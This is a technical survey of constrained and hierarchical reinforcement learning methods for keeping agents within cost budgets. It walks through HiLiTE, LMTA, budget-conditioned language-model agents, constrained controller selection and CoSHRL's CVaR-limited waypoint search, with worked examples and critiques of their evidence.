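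The experiments depart from the theory in other ways. The agents start with a random policy, which may already exceed the limit, and when a policy is unsafe they switch to updates that only reduce cost. In the grid test, the agent usually takes the action with the best estimate, so a slight change in the estimates can abruptly change its choice. The value estimates also use a discount factor of 0.99, although the theory has no discounting. If each of 200 steps costs 1, the discounted estimate of the total halfway through the episode is about 126 instead of 200, so the agent would appear to meet a limit of 150.

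Despite this, the method worked fairly well. Over 20 training runs on the grid, it kept to the limit better than a method based on Lyapunov functions, though with a somewhat lower return. Its violations came very early in training. On three simulated movement tasks, it stayed within the limit for most of training. The exception was Point-Circle, where some runs with one of the two learning algorithms tested ended in unsafe states from which the agent could not recover.

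### One limit at the upper level

In HiLiTE, the upper level picks a subgoal from a small fixed set, and the lower level takes up to M steps to reach it. Write C(s) for the expected cost of the trip that starts in s. The upper level has two cost estimates, both of which add up whole trips:

K_u(sₜ) = E[ C(sₜ) + C(sₜ₊₁) + … ],

B_u(sₜ) = E[ C(sₜ) + C(sₜ₋₁) + … ].

In these formulas t counts upper-level decisions, not primitive steps. The present trip appears in both sums, so the condition becomes

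B_u(s) + K_u(s) − C(s) ≤ d.

Suppose that the trips so far have cost a total of 4 on average, the next will cost 3 and the rest will cost a total of 2. The overall cost is 7 + 5 − 3 = 9, where 3 is subtracted because both 7 and 5 include the next trip. This is within a limit of 10. A trip costing 5, to a subgoal on the far side of a crowd, would raise the total to 11, so the upper level should pick another subgoal. Pankayaraj and Varakantham write the condition as an average over the states that the upper level visits. This is weaker than requiring it in every state, because a low total in one state can offset a high total in another.

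The lower level has no cost limit. Pankayaraj and Varakantham considered giving it one with each subgoal, but there would be infinitely many combinations of subgoal and limit to learn, and it is hard to divide the total without being too cautious or too bold. The lower level instead maximises

Q_L(s, a) − λ Q_L^C(s, a),

where Q_L is the expected intrinsic reward, Q_L^C is the expected future cost of the trip and λ is the price of cost. "Intrinsic" means that the agent's designers create this reward for the lower level, separately from the reward for the whole task. It is positive when the agent reaches the subgoal and zero everywhere else. Pankayaraj and Varakantham argue that with the usual distance-based reward and a cost limit, an agent might learn to stop short of the subgoal to save cost.

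With a reward of 10 for reaching the subgoal and λ = 0.5, a direct route that costs 8 is worth 10 − 4 = 6, while a detour that costs 2 is worth 9, so the lower level takes the detour. But if the building is busy and even the cheapest route costs 24, the trip is worth −2, and waiting in an empty corner is worth 0. The new reward therefore makes stopping short less attractive but doesn't prevent it.

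The episode limit affects the lower level only through the choice of subgoal. The lower level's objective does not depend on how much of the budget is left, so it takes the same route to a given subgoal with 1 unit remaining as with 10. As in other call-and-return methods, the upper level can respond only when the trip ends.

### Three navigation tasks

Pankayaraj and Varakantham tested HiLiTE on three tasks in which the agent earns a reward only for reaching particular places, and each step onto a hazard costs 10:

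- In a version of the four rooms, the agent gets 1,000 for reaching the goal. The short path leads through pits, so it has to find a long way round.
- In a grid with a key, the goal is worth 5,000 if the agent has picked up the key and 1,000 if it hasn't.
- In a continuous puddle world, the agent gets 1,000 for reaching the goal and has to take a longer route to stay dry.

They compared it with three baselines. Two were flat methods, the backward-value method of Satija and colleagues and the Lyapunov method, which also turns the episode's cost limit into local conditions. The third was a hierarchical agent with no cost constraint. Training lasted about 200,000 episodes.

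| Task | Limit | Flat, backward values | Flat, Lyapunov | HiLiTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 30 | Over the limit | Over the limit | Within the limit, with the same return as the unconstrained hierarchy |
| Grid with a key | 60 or 90 | Within the limit, much lower return | Within the limit, much lower return | Well within the limit, with almost the return of the unconstrained hierarchy |
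| Puddle world | 20 | Did not reach the goal | Exceeded the limit at first, later met it but stopped reaching the goal | Within the limit, with a higher return |

On the grid, HiLiTE gave similar results with three subgoals and with seven. In the four rooms, it learned its policy very quickly. The puddle limit is 20 in the text but 30 in the chart's heading.

These results come from learning curves of average return and average cost. The paper has no table of final values and no separate test of the trained agents, so the evidence about safety after training is the end of each curve. The averages also can't show how often individual episodes exceeded the limit during training. The main text doesn't give the episode length or the number of training runs, so it is hard to judge how long these "long-horizon" tasks are or how much the results vary.

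### Do flat methods fail on hard tasks?

Pankayaraj and Varakantham claim that existing constrained methods perform poorly on tasks with long episodes or sparse rewards. Their two flat baselines failed on all three tasks, either by exceeding the cost limit or by earning too little. But HiLiTE also had subgoals chosen by its designers, which the flat methods lacked. On the grid, these included the cell with the key, whereas a flat agent has to find the key by trial and error before it can learn that the key is worth 4,000 points.

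The experiments also don't show how much the backward values contribute. On the grid, HiLiTE stayed well below both limits, so the lower level's penalty on cost may have been enough to keep the agent safe, and the upper level's condition may rarely have made a difference. Running HiLiTE with the penalty but without the condition would have tested this.

Later work with Varakantham as a co-author supports part of the claim. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) tested flat methods on another grid. The preprint, *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), describes an 8 × 8 grid with episodes of up to 200 steps, a cost limit of 2 and a cost of between 1 and 1.5 for each pit. Averaged over five runs, the backward-value method converged most slowly and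 still exceeded the limit, while the Lyapunov method incurred more than twice the permitted cost.

However, the two new methods in that work are also flat, and both met the limit after 1,000 episodes while earning a high return. They use the actual cost so far instead of an estimate. Jiang and colleagues blame the older methods' failures on inaccurate cost estimates, which fits the results better than blaming the lack of a hierarchy. The original backward-value method also performed reasonably well on a 12 × 12 grid with 200-step episodes and a single large reward at the goal. The evidence therefore shows that two particular flat methods can fail on such tasks, but it doesn't establish that flat methods fail in general.

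### What the proofs cover when both levels learn

Pankayaraj and Varakantham's main theoretical result is that backward values can be used at the upper level. They assume that every lower-level trip ends after a finite number of steps, and that the trips' starting states come from a stable mixture of the states that upper-level policies produce. Under these assumptions, they sketch a proof that each level has a unique long-run distribution of states and that the upper level can learn B_u from forward experience.

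Part of the proof bounds the average time the lower level takes to return to a given state. If a trip visits the state with probability α and lasts at most T_max steps, the average is at most T_max/α. If 1% of trips visit the state and each trip lasts at most 50 steps, the bound is 5,000 steps. This average is finite, as the theorem requires, but both policies may change many times before the agent has enough data on that state.

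Pankayaraj and Varakantham say their result lets them use the safety guarantees of Satija and colleagues. Those guarantees assume the environment stays the same and only the policy changes. For the upper level, the lower level is part of the environment, and a change in the lower level's behavior can push the total cost over the limit even if the upper-level policy stays the same. To keep the guarantees, the designer would have to freeze the lower level or strictly limit how much both levels change together.

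If the lower level is frozen, a hierarchy permits a larger policy change than a flat policy does. In the 200-step grid, if each trip lasts 20 steps, the upper level makes 10 decisions and a trip can cost up to 200. The permitted change is then 10 / (2 × 200 × 10²) = 0.00025, which is 20 times that of the flat policy but still too small to be practical.

Estimation errors can also hide a violation of the cost limit. To reduce noise, Pankayaraj and Varakantham replace the observed cost of each trip with the lower level's estimate, so any consistent error in that estimate is added to the upper level's total on every trip. If the lower level underestimates each of six trips by 0.5, a true total of 12 is estimated as 9, which appears to satisfy a limit of 10. The upper level's own estimates add further error. HiLiTE complied with the limit during learning in experiments, but because of these errors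 the proofs don't guarantee that it will.

### Different histories in the same state

Even a perfect backward value is an average over all the ways of reaching a state. In the three-step example, B is 5 in the lobby, but the robot has incurred a cost of either 7 or 3. If it goes on to the front office, its total will be 12 or 8. The condition in the lobby is the same in both cases, so the robot can't use it to choose the archive only on evenings when it came through the main corridor.

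Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies*, measured what such information is worth in a small problem with ten steps and a cost limit of 15. They compared the best policy that sees only the state with the best one that also sees how the cost so far ranks among its possible values:

| What must be at most 15 | Best return from the state alone | Best return with the rank of the cost so far |
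|---|---|---|
| Average cost over all runs | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| Average cost over the worst half of runs | 12.07 | 14.40 |
| Average cost over the worst tenth of runs | 9.40 | 13.93 |

The extra information made no difference when the limit was on expected cost, the only kind HiLiTE addresses. It mattered more as the limit focused more on the worst runs. To provide this information, Yang and colleagues learn the whole distribution of past cost for each state instead of only its mean. They use invertible functions, so the agent can enter its actual cost so far and get back its rank in that distribution. In the lobby, for instance, a cost of 7 would be in the upper half.

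Their agent needs its actual cost so far to look up the rank. If it can observe costs as they occur, it can easily add them up and include the sum directly in its state, as Jiang and colleagues' agents do. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) does the same in a different setting.

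## Dividing one cost budget among subtasks

An agent that adds up its own costs knows how much of its budget is left, but it must still decide how much to allocate to the next subtask. HiLiTE avoids this decision by giving its lower level no cost limit. In *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham give two requirements for a hierarchy that does set limits. The subtasks' cost thresholds must fit within the total budget, and the lower level must maximize reward under any of those thresholds.

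Researchers wrote in 2024 that, as far as they knew, every constrained reinforcement learning method needed retraining whenever the cost threshold changed. If so, an upper level that changed the threshold from call to call would need a new lower-level policy each time.

### The best split

Suppose the subtasks are known, and let Rᵢ(bᵢ) be the most reward that subtask i can earn at a cost of at most bᵢ. The upper level has to

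maximise Σ Rᵢ(bᵢ) subject to Σ bᵢ ≤ d and every bᵢ ≥ 0.

If one more unit of budget would earn 3 in one subtask and 1 in another, moving a small amount ε to the more productive one raises the total reward by 2ε and leaves the total cost unchanged. A split can therefore be optimal only if no such move helps. Setting the derivatives of Σ Rᵢ(bᵢ) − λ(Σ bᵢ − d) to zero expresses this as

Rᵢ′(bᵢ) = λ for every subtask with a positive share,

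and Rᵢ′(0) ≤ λ for a subtask that gets nothing. All funded subtasks have the same marginal reward. If returns diminish, so that each additional unit earns no more than the one before, any split that satisfies this rule and uses the whole budget is optimal.

For example, let the budget d be 10, and suppose subtask A earns a reward of 1 per unit of cost, while subtask B earns 3 per unit for the first 8 units and nothing after that. An equal split earns 5 + 15 = 20. Giving B the whole budget earns 24 and wastes 2 units. The best split gives B 8 units and A the other 2, and earns 24 + 2 = 26. B's marginal reward drops from 3 to 0 at 8 units, so it has no single value there, but λ = 1 lies between the two. An eleventh unit of budget would go to A and also earn 1.

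The rule can fail for subtasks that earn nothing below a minimum budget. Suppose two crossings each earn 10 and cost 6, and the robot can't start one with less. If each crossing gets 5 units, a little more budget would earn nothing in either, so the marginal rewards are equal even though the robot earns nothing. Giving 6 of the 10 units to one crossing earns 10. If the limit applies only to the average cost per evening, the robot can do better by also making the other crossing on two evenings out of three. Its average cost is then 10 and its average reward 16.7, but it incurs a cost of 12 on each of those two evenings.

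Often the robot can't fix every share in advance, because it doesn't know which subtasks the evening will bring. It can instead allocate one share at a time. Let J(s, B) be the most reward it can expect from state s with B units left. Then

J(s, B) = max E[ r + J(s′, B − c) ],

where the maximum is over the next subtask and its allocation b ≤ B, and r, c and s′ are the reward, cost and end state of that subtask. Only the cost actually incurred comes off the budget, so later subtasks can use whatever this one leaves. The agent should raise the allocation until one more unit would earn as much now as it would later. If every subtask stays within its allocation, the total can't exceed d. The hard parts are learning J and getting the lower level to comply.

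### Choosing a subgoal and then an allocation

Wang, Wang and Pajarinen (2026), in *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning*, describe a planner called LMTA that allocates a budget in this step-by-step way. In their main tests, an agent has a limited number of moves on a network with 500 nodes. One task is to choose where to start a message that may or may not spread further, and the other is to plan routes over several days that collect rewards. Each upper-level decision goes as follows:

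1. A neural network compresses the current state into a short list of numbers.
2. A tree search tries out sequences of subgoals from a finite, learned set. For each subgoal, a learned model predicts the resulting state and total reward in one step, however many moves the subgoal would take.
3. The planner selects a subgoal, favouring those that the search visited most.
4. A separate budget policy takes the state and the subgoal as inputs and draws an allocation between zero and the remaining budget.
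5. The lower level acts until the subgoal ends or the allocation runs out.

Every move uses one unit and no allocation can exceed what is left, so the total always stays within the budget.

The search covers subgoals but not allocations, because including both would make the tree too large. With 20 subgoals and 50 possible allocations, each decision would have 1,000 branches instead of 20. The model's predictions are therefore averages over the allocations that the budget policy tends to choose. The search can't compare allocating 3 units to a subgoal with allocating 8, so the budget policy has to learn the difference. Its training target is the reward from the present subgoal plus the search's discounted value for the next state. Allocating one more unit now can raise the reward and, if the value estimate reflects the remaining budget, lowers the next state's value. Training therefore pushes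 the allocation towards the point where these two effects balance, as the marginal rule requires.

Wang and colleagues built up their method in stages, which helps to show how much the allocation itself matters. The table gives average rewards over ten training runs with a budget of 70:

| Version | Spreading a message | Planning routes |
|---|---|---|
| Upper level sets only an allocation | 301.5 | 13.0 |
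| A search also picks a subgoal for the lower level | 309.5 | 17.0 |
| The allocation depends on the subgoal | 314.7 | 22.8 |
| Full LMTA | 324.2 | 31.6 |
| Full LMTA without the tree search | 307.3 | 15.9 |

The version in the top row works like WS-option, the method in *Sequential Stochastic Combinatorial Optimization Using Hierarchal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where the upper level's option is only the budget for the current step. Matching the allocation to the subgoal raised the reward for routes by about a third. A route's value depends on where the agent goes, so an allocation without a destination is less useful for routes. For messages, the gain of 5.1 could be due to chance, since each figure has a standard error of about 3.7.

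When the budget for routes rose from 60 to 70, the reward of the simpler method, WS-option, fell from 17.0 to 13.0. Over the same increase, the reward of a simple greedy rule rose from 21.9 to 23.6, and LMTA's rose from 30.4 to 31.6. A larger budget can't lower an optimal planner's reward, so WS-option must have used its budget far from optimally.

LMTA meets the requirement on the upper level, but only for a budget of moves. Its lower level receives the subgoal as an input but not the allocation, which only determines when the lower level must stop. The lower level therefore has no direct way to choose a quick, modest action when the allocation is 3 moves and a slower, better one when it is 30.

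### Sewer repairs with a price list

*Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (Fard and Yuan, 2025) describes a system that plans five years of sewer cleaning for a municipality in Ontario. The system can spend up to $500,000 in total and must spend between $95,000 and $105,000 each year. Flushing the sewers in an area costs $3 per metre and restores them to their best condition.

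The upper level observes the condition of each area, the year and the share of the budget that remains. It outputs a fraction, which the system converts into an amount between the yearly minimum and maximum. The system must also hold back enough to pay the minimum in every remaining year, so the budget for year t is the smaller of

- the amount that the upper level chose, and
- $500,000 minus the budgets of earlier years minus $95,000 for each later year.

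If the upper level allocates $105,000 to each of the first two years, the third year can have at most $500,000 − $210,000 − $190,000 = $100,000. If the upper level allocates all of that, the last two years get $95,000 each. The published formula, presumably because of a misprint, takes the larger of the two amounts, which would allow $120,000 in the first year and break the yearly limit.

The lower level receives the state and the upper level's decision, and gives each area a priority. An optimisation program then solves a knapsack problem, choosing the set of areas to flush that has the highest total value within the cost limit. The value of flushing an area is its priority times the improvement in its condition by next year. With equal priorities, the program would maximise only next year's condition. By learning the priorities, the agent can favour repairs whose benefits come later.

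Fard and Yuan compared their system with deep Q-learning, a flat method that estimates the value of each affordable combination of areas. Condition runs from 1 (pristine) to 5 (failed), so lower scores are better:

| Areas | Affordable combinations per year | Flat method | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 1.4744 | 1.4723 |
| 15 | 364 | 1.6629 | 1.5368 |
| 20 | 7,448 | 1.8128 | 1.5375 |

With ten areas, an exhaustive search found an optimum of 1.4687. The flat method reached it in 9 of 100 training runs. The hierarchy never did, but 86 of its runs ended at 1.4691, which is nearly as good. With 20 areas, the hierarchy's score was 15% better than the flat method's. The hierarchy outputs one number for the budget and one for each area, while the flat method needs an output for every combination that fits the budget.

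These results show little about how to divide the budget between years, because the upper level could change each year's spending by only 5% either way. They also don't show that the hierarchy is safer than the flat method, which chose only among affordable combinations. They do show that, for this kind of cost, one system can meet both of Lu and colleagues' requirements. The yearly budgets fit within the total, and the knapsack program can find a set of repairs for any permitted budget.

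### Costs that nobody knows in advance

LMTA and the sewer system can keep exactly to their budgets because each action's cost is known in advance. A move uses one unit, and flushing a kilometre of pipe costs $3,000. A message may fail to spread and pipes deteriorate unpredictably, but this uncertainty affects only the reward, so the agent can check a plan's cost before carrying it out.

The cleaning robot has no such list of costs for near-contacts with people. Suppose a crossing costs 2 on nine evenings out of ten and 12 on the tenth, for an average of 3. An allocation of 3 covers the average cost but not the tenth evening. An allocation of 12 would cover every crossing, but it exceeds the whole evening's budget of 10, so the robot could never cross. Stopping the crossing once its cost reaches 3 helps only if the robot can immediately get clear of people.

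Dividing the budget can therefore guarantee that the subtasks' thresholds add up to d, but not that their total cost stays within d. Good estimates may be enough to keep the average cost within a limit, but they aren't enough to keep every run within it.

### One policy for many budgets

A lower-level policy can work under any cost threshold if it takes the remaining budget as an input. If the remaining budget is b and a step incurs cost c, the next step starts with b − c. The same trained policy can then drive quickly past people when b is 9 and wait in an alcove when b is 1.

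*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) explains why the best policy can depend on the state and remaining budget alone when the limit applies to every run. Two runs that reach the same state with the same remaining budget have the same possible futures, and the same ones keep the total cost within the limit, however each run got there.

Discounting changes the update slightly. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), the remaining budget becomes (b − c)/γ, because later costs count for less. At γ = 0.99, a budget of 10 becomes 9.09 after a cost of 1. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a similar update for agents that learn from recorded data, and rules out actions that are unsafe for the remaining budget. The same approach can handle several limits at once by keeping a separate budget for each type of cost.

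A limit on expected cost requires a different approach, because an unlucky run may incur a higher cost than average without breaking the limit. In *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019), the policy outputs both an action and the budget for the next step. It therefore divides the budget one step at a time and can learn to reserve some for later, instead of just subtracting the cost already incurred.

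Lu and colleagues' claim that all constrained methods needed retraining was already too broad in 2024. *Saute RL* had reported in 2022 that one policy could generalise across safety budgets, because the budget is the starting value of one of the policy's inputs. Lu and colleagues cited this method but objected that it prevents only worst-case violations and can't enforce limits on expected cost or CVaR.

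A policy that takes a budget as input would also help the upper level. Its value estimate V(s, b) approximates the reward curve Rᵢ(b) used in the division problem, so V(s, b + 1) − V(s, b) estimates the marginal reward of one more unit of budget. The upper level could compare these differences across subtasks instead of learning good allocations by trial and error.

### Agents that adapt to unseen budgets

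Among these works, the broadest test of budget-conditioned policies uses language-model agents. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write Python code to complete requests in simulated apps. Each episode's budget limits one of steps, app calls, or generated tokens (words and word fragments). The agent sees its total and remaining budget as text at every turn.

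Telling an agent its budget did not reliably keep it within that budget. With a budget of 36 steps, the untrained models completed only 37% and 19% of the tasks within it. Training on task success alone helped, but those agents still often exceeded the budget because their reward did not depend on staying within it.

Lamb and colleagues therefore compared ways of including the budget in the reward. The table shows four of them, with the average gap between each one's rate of success within budget and the best rate that any method achieved at the same budget:

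| What happens when an episode goes over budget in training | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| It stops at the limit | 7.6 |
| It continues, but earns nothing | 3.3 |
| It continues, and earns −1 | 6.0 |
| It continues, and loses a learned price plus a penalty for the size of the overrun | 2.9 |

Giving a reward of −1 for overspending generally led to the best compliance but fewer successes. If overspending earns a reward of zero, it is no worse than failing within the budget, so an agent close to the limit may as well keep trying. With a reward of −1, the agent does better to give up before the limit than to keep trying and exceed it.

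Letting episodes run past the limit probably helped because the agents could learn from their overruns. Overruns are harmless when the cost is tokens in a simulation, but a robot trained this way around people would have more near-contacts with them than its limit allows. The most successful training rules here may therefore be unsuitable for real hazards.

The better agents made more app calls per step when they had fewer steps, about 1.9 with a budget of 10 steps compared with about 1.5 or 1.6 with 32. Agents trained only on success made about one call per step with either budget. Training used six budgets for each resource. On AppWorld, the improvements carried over to budgets between those six and, for steps and app calls, to budgets outside the training range.

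This weakens the 2024 judgement on the lower level but does not overturn it. One policy can now adapt to thresholds unseen in training, which was the main obstacle. But Lu and colleagues asked for the most reward under any threshold, and no agent here was best at every budget or always stayed within its limit. Lamb and colleagues say that a strict budget still needs an external cutoff. Most of their comparisons also use a single training run, and they leave partly random costs, such as waiting time or money, to future work.

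The agents are also flat, so the experiments don't test whether an upper level could divide a budget among them. Of the systems described here, only the sewer planner has both a learned allocation and a lower level that responds to it, and its costs are known. For random hazards, the judgement about combining the requirements still looks right, although each requirement alone is now less demanding than it seemed in 2024.

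### One price instead of many shares

The upper level can avoid allocating shares by applying the same penalty λ per unit of cost to every subtask. Each subtask then maximises Rᵢ(bᵢ) − λbᵢ by incurring cost until its marginal reward falls to λ. Because all subtasks share the same λ, their marginal rewards are equal, as the best split requires. The upper level only has to find the λ at which the subtasks' costs add up to d.

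A price doesn't always determine the split. In the example with d = 10, at any price between 1 and 3, B uses 8 units and A uses none, so 2 units are wasted. Below 1, A would use as much as it could and exceed the budget. At exactly 1, A earns the same net reward whatever it uses, so another rule has to set its share at 2. In the example with two crossings that each cost 6 and earn 10, a price below 1.67 makes both worthwhile, for a total cost of 12, and a higher price makes neither worthwhile. No price selects exactly one crossing, but a knapsack program easily would. Fard and Yuan mention this kind of gap as a reason multiplier-based methods may miss the best maintenance plan when several agents share a budget.

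Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, use a weight on cost to choose among ready-made controllers. Before each episode, an upper-level supervisor observes the conditions, such as the weight a drone is carrying, and selects one controller, which acts as an option lasting the whole episode. The supervisor then observes the performance loss and the cost. It must keep the expected cost, averaged over all conditions, within a budget. This divides the budget among conditions instead of subtasks, so a policy may exceed it with heavy loads if it stays far enough below it with light ones.

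In every round, the supervisor estimates each controller's loss and cost and scores it by loss + μ × cost, where μ is the multiplier. It usually picks the controller with the lowest score but sometimes tries others. μ is zero if that keeps the estimated average cost within the budget. Otherwise, a search finds the smallest μ, up to a fixed maximum, that brings the cost down to the budget.

Suppose a fast controller has a loss of 0.2 and a cost of 14, and a slow one has a loss of 0.6 and a cost of 6. Ignoring the occasional trials, their scores are equal at μ = 0.05, since 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.6 + 0.3. The supervisor picks the fast controller when μ is lower and the slow one when it is higher, so the cost drops from 14 to 6 and never equals a budget of 10. Pandit and colleagues solve this by mixing the choices on either side of the drop. Here, using each controller half the time gives an expected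 cost of 10. In the example with subtasks A and B, the missing rule at λ = 1 serves the same purpose.

### Underspending that hides overspending

An ordinary Lagrange multiplier depends on the whole history of past costs, so the usual guarantees limit only the sum of the differences from the budget. Suppose the cleaning robot has a budget of 10 per evening, and its policy's expected cost alternates between 14 and 6. Over 100 evenings, the differences of +4 and −4 add up to zero, so the policy appears to comply perfectly even though it exceeded the budget on 50 of them.

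Pandit and colleagues instead add up only the excesses, which total 50 × 4 = 200 here. Their multiplier depends only on current estimates, so staying under budget in earlier rounds can't lower it. They prove that, with high probability, the total excess grows at most about as fast as the square root of the number of rounds, multiplied by a factor that depends on the estimation error. If that error stays roughly constant, quadrupling the number of rounds would roughly double the bound, and the average excess per round would shrink towards zero. The proof assumes that the models used for estimation can represent the true costs and losses, and that some known policy stays below the budget by a known margin.

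They tested this on a simulated drone with six controllers and a budget of 1.75 cm for the average overshoot above a target height. In another test, the supervisor chose among eight thermostat schedules for a simulated building, with a budget for discomfort. Averaged over ten runs, the total excess over budget was 6 to 9 times lower than with two methods that let past savings offset later excesses. The drone's total performance shortfall was also lower, at 57 compared with 94 and 88.

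The older methods started with no penalty on cost, so they exceeded the budget until the penalty had risen. On the drone, this period lasted about 10,000 episodes and accounted for more than half of their total excess, while for the new method it lasted fewer than 1,000 episodes. After that, the older methods' penalties kept rising and falling, and their policies went over the budget about four times as often as the new method's on the drone and nine times as often in the building.

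The maximum price also matters. When Pandit and colleagues capped it at 0.1 in the building, below the 0.31 needed to meet the budget, discomfort stayed at almost three times the budget for the whole run. Energy use was very low, but only because the supervisor gave little weight to comfort.

Whether savings should be allowed to offset excesses depends on what the limit is for. Within an episode, a total budget lets one subtask use less so that another can use more, and forbidding this would bring back the equal split that earned 20 instead of 26. Between episodes, offsetting can put the people in the building at greater risk one evening because the robot was cautious on another. Lamb and colleagues face the same problem with different budgets. If agents overspend on 20% of episodes with tight budgets and never with generous ones, the average may be an acceptable 10%. They therefore learn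 a separate penalty on cost for each training budget, so that compliance with a generous budget can't make up for overspending on a tight one.

Counting only excesses can still miss some bad runs, because Pandit and colleagues compare the budget with each policy's expected cost, and an acceptable average can include evenings with very high costs. A variant of their method enforces the budget separately under every set of conditions, so light loads can't offset heavy ones. However, it requires a policy that is safe under all conditions, and it also limits only expected cost.

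Pandit and colleagues leave the extension to reinforcement learning for future work, and a chain of options would make the right penalty weight harder to find. On the drone, tightening the budget from 2 cm to 0.5 cm raised the ideal weight from 0.11 to 6.04. If a robot uses up its budget over an evening, the ideal weight could change similarly between its first option and its last, and a weight set at the start would not reflect that.

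## CoSHRL and the search for waypoints within the limit

In Constrained Search with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning (CoSHRL), the upper level plans the whole route before the agent moves and rejects any route whose predicted total cost exceeds the limit. The lower level only has to travel between nearby points and has no limit of its own. The method needs neither a separate budget for each subtask nor a penalty on cost. In *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham chose this design because they saw no practical way to constrain two learning levels at once. *Conditioning Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning on Flexible Constraints* (Lu, Varakantham and Sinha, 2023) describes the method under its earlier name, CoP-RL. The pseudocode and maze results discussed here come from that version.

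### Learning what a short trip costs

The lower level is first trained to reach nearby goals from random starting states. Every step earns a reward of −1, so the expected return V(s, g) is minus the expected number of steps from s to g. Costs play no part in this training, so the agent goes straight through a hazard if that is the quickest way.

Once this policy is fixed, another network learns how much cost the policy incurs between s and g. The network outputs a probability distribution, as a list of probabilities for evenly spaced cost values. Suppose a step costs 1, and the rest of the trip from the next state costs 0 with probability 0.7 and 1 with probability 0.3. The training target for the current state is a cost of 1 with probability 0.7 and 2 with probability 0.3.

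The list of values is finite, so any probability shifted past the last value is added to that value. If the highest value is 20, a trip that costs 30 counts as 20. Lu and colleagues name rounding and this cutoff as the two sources of error in such a representation. The cutoff leads to underestimating the cost of the worst trips, and a limit on CVaR depends on those trips.

### Growing a tree of waypoints

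The upper level uses a search algorithm called ConstrainedRRT*. It extends Informed RRT*, a path planner from robotics that grows a tree of possible routes by sampling random points (RRT stands for rapidly exploring random tree). Each iteration goes as follows:

1. The planner samples a random point. If it already knows a route to the goal, it samples only inside an ellipse around the start and the goal, which excludes points too far away to lie on a shorter route.
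2. It finds the nearest node of the tree. If the point is too far from that node, the planner moves it closer, because the lower level's estimates are accurate only over short distances.
3. It looks at all nodes near the new point and connects the point to the one that gives the shortest route from the start, measured in the lower level's steps. It considers only connections that keep the route within the cost limit.
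4. It checks whether a detour through the new node would shorten the route to any neighbouring node. If so, and if that route is also within the limit, the neighbour's old connection gives way to the new one.
5. If the new node is in the goal region, the planner records the route.

After a fixed number of iterations, the lower level follows the best route, taking each waypoint in turn as its goal.

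The cost test in steps 3 and 4 adds up the costs of all segments from the start. In an example on the project page for *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, the planner rejects a connection from C to E because the whole route from the start through B and C to E would exceed the limit. It reaches E through D instead. No segment has its own cost limit, so one segment can have a high cost if the rest of the route has a low enough cost.

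### Adding up distributions along a route

The test requires

CVaR(C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ) ≤ d,

where Cᵢ is the random cost of segment i and d is the cost limit, which the paper writes as K. To find the distribution of the sum, the planner combines the segments' distributions by convolution. For two segments,

P(C₁ + C₂ = z) = Σ P(C₁ = x) P(C₂ = z − x),

where the sum is over all possible values x of the first cost.

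For example, suppose the limit is 10 and applies to the average cost over the worst tenth of runs. The cleaning robot can take one of two routes, each with two segments:

| Route | Cost of each segment | Mean total cost | Average total over the worst tenth of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the lobby | Always 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Through the lobby | 0 with probability 0.9, 20 with probability 0.1 | 4 | 22 |

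Convolution gives the lobby route a total cost of 0 with probability 0.81, 20 with probability 0.18 and 40 with probability 0.01. The worst tenth of runs are the 1% that cost 40 and 9% that cost 20, which average 22. The planner rejects this route and sends the robot around the lobby. No limit on the mean could produce this choice, because any limit low enough to reject the lobby route's mean of 4 would also reject the detour's mean of 8.

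The convolution formula multiplies the two probabilities, which is correct only if the segments' costs are independent. Lu and colleagues use the formula without stating this assumption. If one event, such as a reception in the lobby, raises the cost of both segments on the same evening, the total is 40 on a tenth of evenings and the true CVaR is 40. With a limit of 25, the planner would accept the route because it calculates a CVaR of 22. A designer who doubts that the costs are independent can instead add the segments' CVaRs, which here gives 20 + 20 = 40. The CVaR of a sum never exceeds the sum of the CVaRs, so this test never accepts a route over the limit, however the costs are related, but it rejects some routes that are within the limit.

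The cost of a segment can also depend on how the robot finishes the previous one. The estimate for each segment assumes that the robot starts at the waypoint. If the robot cuts the corner or arrives too fast, the cost of the next segment may be higher than predicted.

Anyone implementing a CVaR limit also has to check how CVaR is defined. Lu and colleagues' formula averages all outcomes at or above a quantile of the cost, which can include far more than the worst fraction α when costs are discrete. For example, if a trip costs 20 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise, the average over the worst tenth is 10. But for α = 0.1 the quantile is 0, so the formula averages over all outcomes and gives 1. In their results, however, they report averages over the worst fraction of runs. The meaning of α also varies between papers. In CoSHRL, α = 0.9 refers to the worst 90% of episodes, but it refers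 to the worst tenth in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), which also limits the CVaR of an episode's total cost.

### What the search guarantees

Lu and colleagues state that ConstrainedRRT* is asymptotically optimal. As the number of samples grows without limit, the route it finds should approach the shortest one that satisfies the cost constraint. To achieve this, the planner must look for connections within a large enough radius, which may shrink as the tree fills the space. On a flat map with free area A, the radius after n samples must be at least

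√(3A/π) × √(log n / n).

For an empty 10 × 10 map, this is 2.1 after 100 samples and 0.8 after 1,000.

The result assumes that the lower level has learned distances accurately. Lu and colleagues prove that −V is then a distance metric, which implies that the trip from s to g takes as many steps as the trip back. This symmetry is reasonable for a point moving through a maze but not for a car that has to turn around. The planner also treats the learned cost distributions as correct, so the theorem doesn't bound the cost of the journey if those distributions are wrong.

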